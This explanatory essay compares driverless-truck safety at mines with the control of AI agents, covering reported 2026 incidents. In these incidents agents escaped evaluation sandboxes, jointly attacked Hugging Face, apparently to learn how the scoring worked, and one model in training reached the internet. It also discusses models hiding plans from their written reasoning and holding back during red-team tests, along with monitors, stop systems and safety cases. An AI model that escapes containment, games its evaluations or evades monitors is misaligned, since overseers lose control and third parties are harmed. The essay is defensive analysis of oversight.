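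The investigators' work gets much harder if a model stops writing down what it is doing. The guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a grader penalized a model for planning to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning the plan in its reasoning.

A general-purpose agent also has no fixed task, unlike a haul truck. It might fix a program in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon, so nobody can list every condition it will meet. Khlaaf's answer was to assess a particular application instead of a model in general. This works for the invoice agent but not for an assistant that people buy because it does many things.

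A developer could combine a fixed outer limit, which no user can widen, with permissions that last for one job. A coding agent might get write access to a single repository for an afternoon and have to request any other access. A mine's controller likewise assigns each load within an operating envelope that the assignment can't change. The drawback is that people may get so many approval requests that they soon stop reading them.

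### Missing boundaries and boundaries that agents get round

Mines have dealt with boundaries that exist only on a screen or on paper. The water-cart collision happened because the software's map didn't match the ground, and at least some of the 2026 AI incidents began with the same kind of mismatch. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three organisations were affected and described the evaluations as misconfigured.

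On that description, the evaluators believed a boundary existed when it didn't. The remedy is the same as for a new road at a mine. Someone other than the person who set up the environment should confirm that it is closed, and the software should be unable to start until they have.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI attributed its incidents to insufficient security controls combined with models that had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Insufficient controls are a familiar problem in industry. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier about inadequate monitoring of models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to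 proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI told the Times that it takes such reports seriously.

The second half has no counterpart at a mine, because a truck that slides through a gap in a windrow isn't pursuing a goal. The agents exploited vulnerabilities to get where they went. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

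The two kinds of failure differ in what happens after the repair. Once a crew corrects a map, the truck never takes the phantom turn again, but an agent that still has the same goal may look for another gap after engineers close one in its sandbox. OpenAI tightened its isolation and network restrictions after July, but on 20 September a model in training still found a gap and got limited internet access, IT之家 reports. The gap was an ordinary mistake of the kind mine operators make, and it became an incident only because an agent was looking for a way out.

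Reliability figures mean little against such an agent. Suppose that one key in 10,000 opens a lock. A person who tries one key at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, a respectable failure rate for a safety function. But 1,200 agents that try ten different keys each and tell one another which ones failed will get in, because between them they can try every key. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is misleading for a similar reason. An agent capable enough to get out of a sandbox is probably also better than average at avoiding a monitor, so the two layers tend to fail together. In the mining example, the time between collisions fell from 100 years to 18 when half the first layer's failures were shared.

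Developers can respond by testing each boundary with something that tries to get past it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be unable to reach. This is a much more demanding test than putting an object in front of a truck. But it tests the boundaries only against current models, and a model that held back would not reveal its best route. Withholding a credential is more reliable than forbidding its use, because even a persistent agent can't misuse access it has no way to obtain.

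Developers can also treat an attempted escape as an incident. Mowshowitz would count one from the moment of intent or attempt, even if a safeguard prevents the escape or the model gives up. Western Australia's list of reportable events makes near misses "potentially" reportable, but attempted escapes should be treated more strictly. Unlike a truck's near miss, which may be bad luck on a wet road, a blocked attempt shows that the model is trying to escape, and it may succeed the next time.

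With these additions, a developer can still make good use of a mine's stops, restart rules and change procedures. But mining practice offers no guidance on handling an adversary inside the system's boundary. Developers have to get that from computer security, whose practitioners have always assumed that somebody is trying to get in or out.

### Many fast copies

A controller overseeing 20 trucks can fall behind when it rains. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in July, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Twelve trucks make 66 pairs that could collide, while 1,200 agents make about 719,000 pairs that could share what they have found. No control room staff could follow that many interactions by eye, so software has to monitor them, and people see only what it passes on.

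Software has a large advantage over a truck because it has no momentum. IT之家 describes Control Room, a system that lets OpenAI stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Engineers built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a project's own shutdown fails. A mine's all-stop system is similar, but it can't prevent a truck from sliding down an icy ramp.

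Deciding to stop takes most of the time. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Adding the 35 seconds gives a response time of about an hour.

That would have been quick enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had used their full half hour, they would have had over 29 hours to spare. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because the engineers who built it already knew about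 the incident. September was a fairer test. The system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

An hour is far too long for actions that take seconds. In that time, the first draft of the invoice agent could have sent 1,200 payments. Halting a model's output also doesn't recall a file it has already published. A developer therefore still needs a hold on irreversible actions, like the one on the invoice agent's payments.

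### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, eight days after the model in training reached the internet, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

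Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in detail. The document covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A different team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

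The rough equivalent in Western Australia is the addendum to its project management plan that a mine files when it introduces driverless trucks.

| | Mine introducing driverless trucks | OpenAI's guidelines for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| When the document is due | Before the trucks start work | Before the run starts or continues |
| Who receives it | State regulator | Senior leaders; internal oversight bodies also have access |
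| Who can stop the work | The company or a government inspector | Any one of the senior reviewers |
| What reopens the question | A substantial change to the operation | A new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security flaw |
| What it covers | Machines, roads and people on the site | Reinforcement-learning training, but not deployment |

Mines could borrow the idea of the dissent report. At Wilpinjong, someone assigned to argue against the decision to run manned machines without collision avoidance might have asked what would protect the excavator if the windrow had a gap.

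The reviewers are the weak point of OpenAI's version. They all work for the company whose schedule a veto would delay, and executives put the schedule first when employees raised concerns before July. OpenAI would hold the leader of each run accountable for its safety case and consider this in performance reviews, which should help. Mowshowitz would also like to give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that more than one level of management can stop a run.

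A training run is also harder to describe than a fleet. Training changes the model continually, whereas the truck in a mine's plan stays the same until someone changes it. An argument about the model at the start may no longer be true a week later. OpenAI's requirement to have a case before continuing, as well as before starting, partly addresses this, as does the rule that a newly found flaw triggers a plan to pause every affected run. A developer would still have to decide how much a model may change before someone repeats the assessment, as a mine must when it makes ten small changes in a year.

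Deployment needs its own safety case, because a safety case is an argument about a system in a given context. A model that is safe on an isolated cluster may not be safe with access to an employee's email. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

Pausing AI development is expensive, as pausing work at a mine is. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. After the September incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days.

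### Outside checks and shared thresholds

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

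Four supported claims would be much better than one, but they aren't independent. The second and fourth would both fail if a model could recognise tests and keep its plans out of its written reasoning. The third might fail too, because an attempt that left no trace in the reasoning would be harder to notice.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms Mowshowitz quotes give Apollo the right to inspect and publish, but include no power to halt a run. He thinks the arrangement is valuable but falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access",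 with exceptions such as the design of its models.

Voluntary caution also puts a company at a disadvantage to less cautious competitors. When a regulator requires every mine to slow its trucks in the rain, no mine loses ground to another by complying. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, complains that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and that none should pass one without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In September, Mowshowitz reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

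To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*)

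A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity also depends on the passage and on how the model divides text into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both before comparing figures.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. That is sensible, but no known formula connects reliable monitoring to perplexity. A mine can set a speed limit because engineers can calculate a truck's stopping distance at each speed, but nobody can yet calculate how much monitoring a model needs at a perplexity of 4. GPT-6.1 Astra is also a reason not to rely on a capability score alone, since it was shelved over its honesty and respect for scope, which a measure of how well it predicts text doesn't capture.
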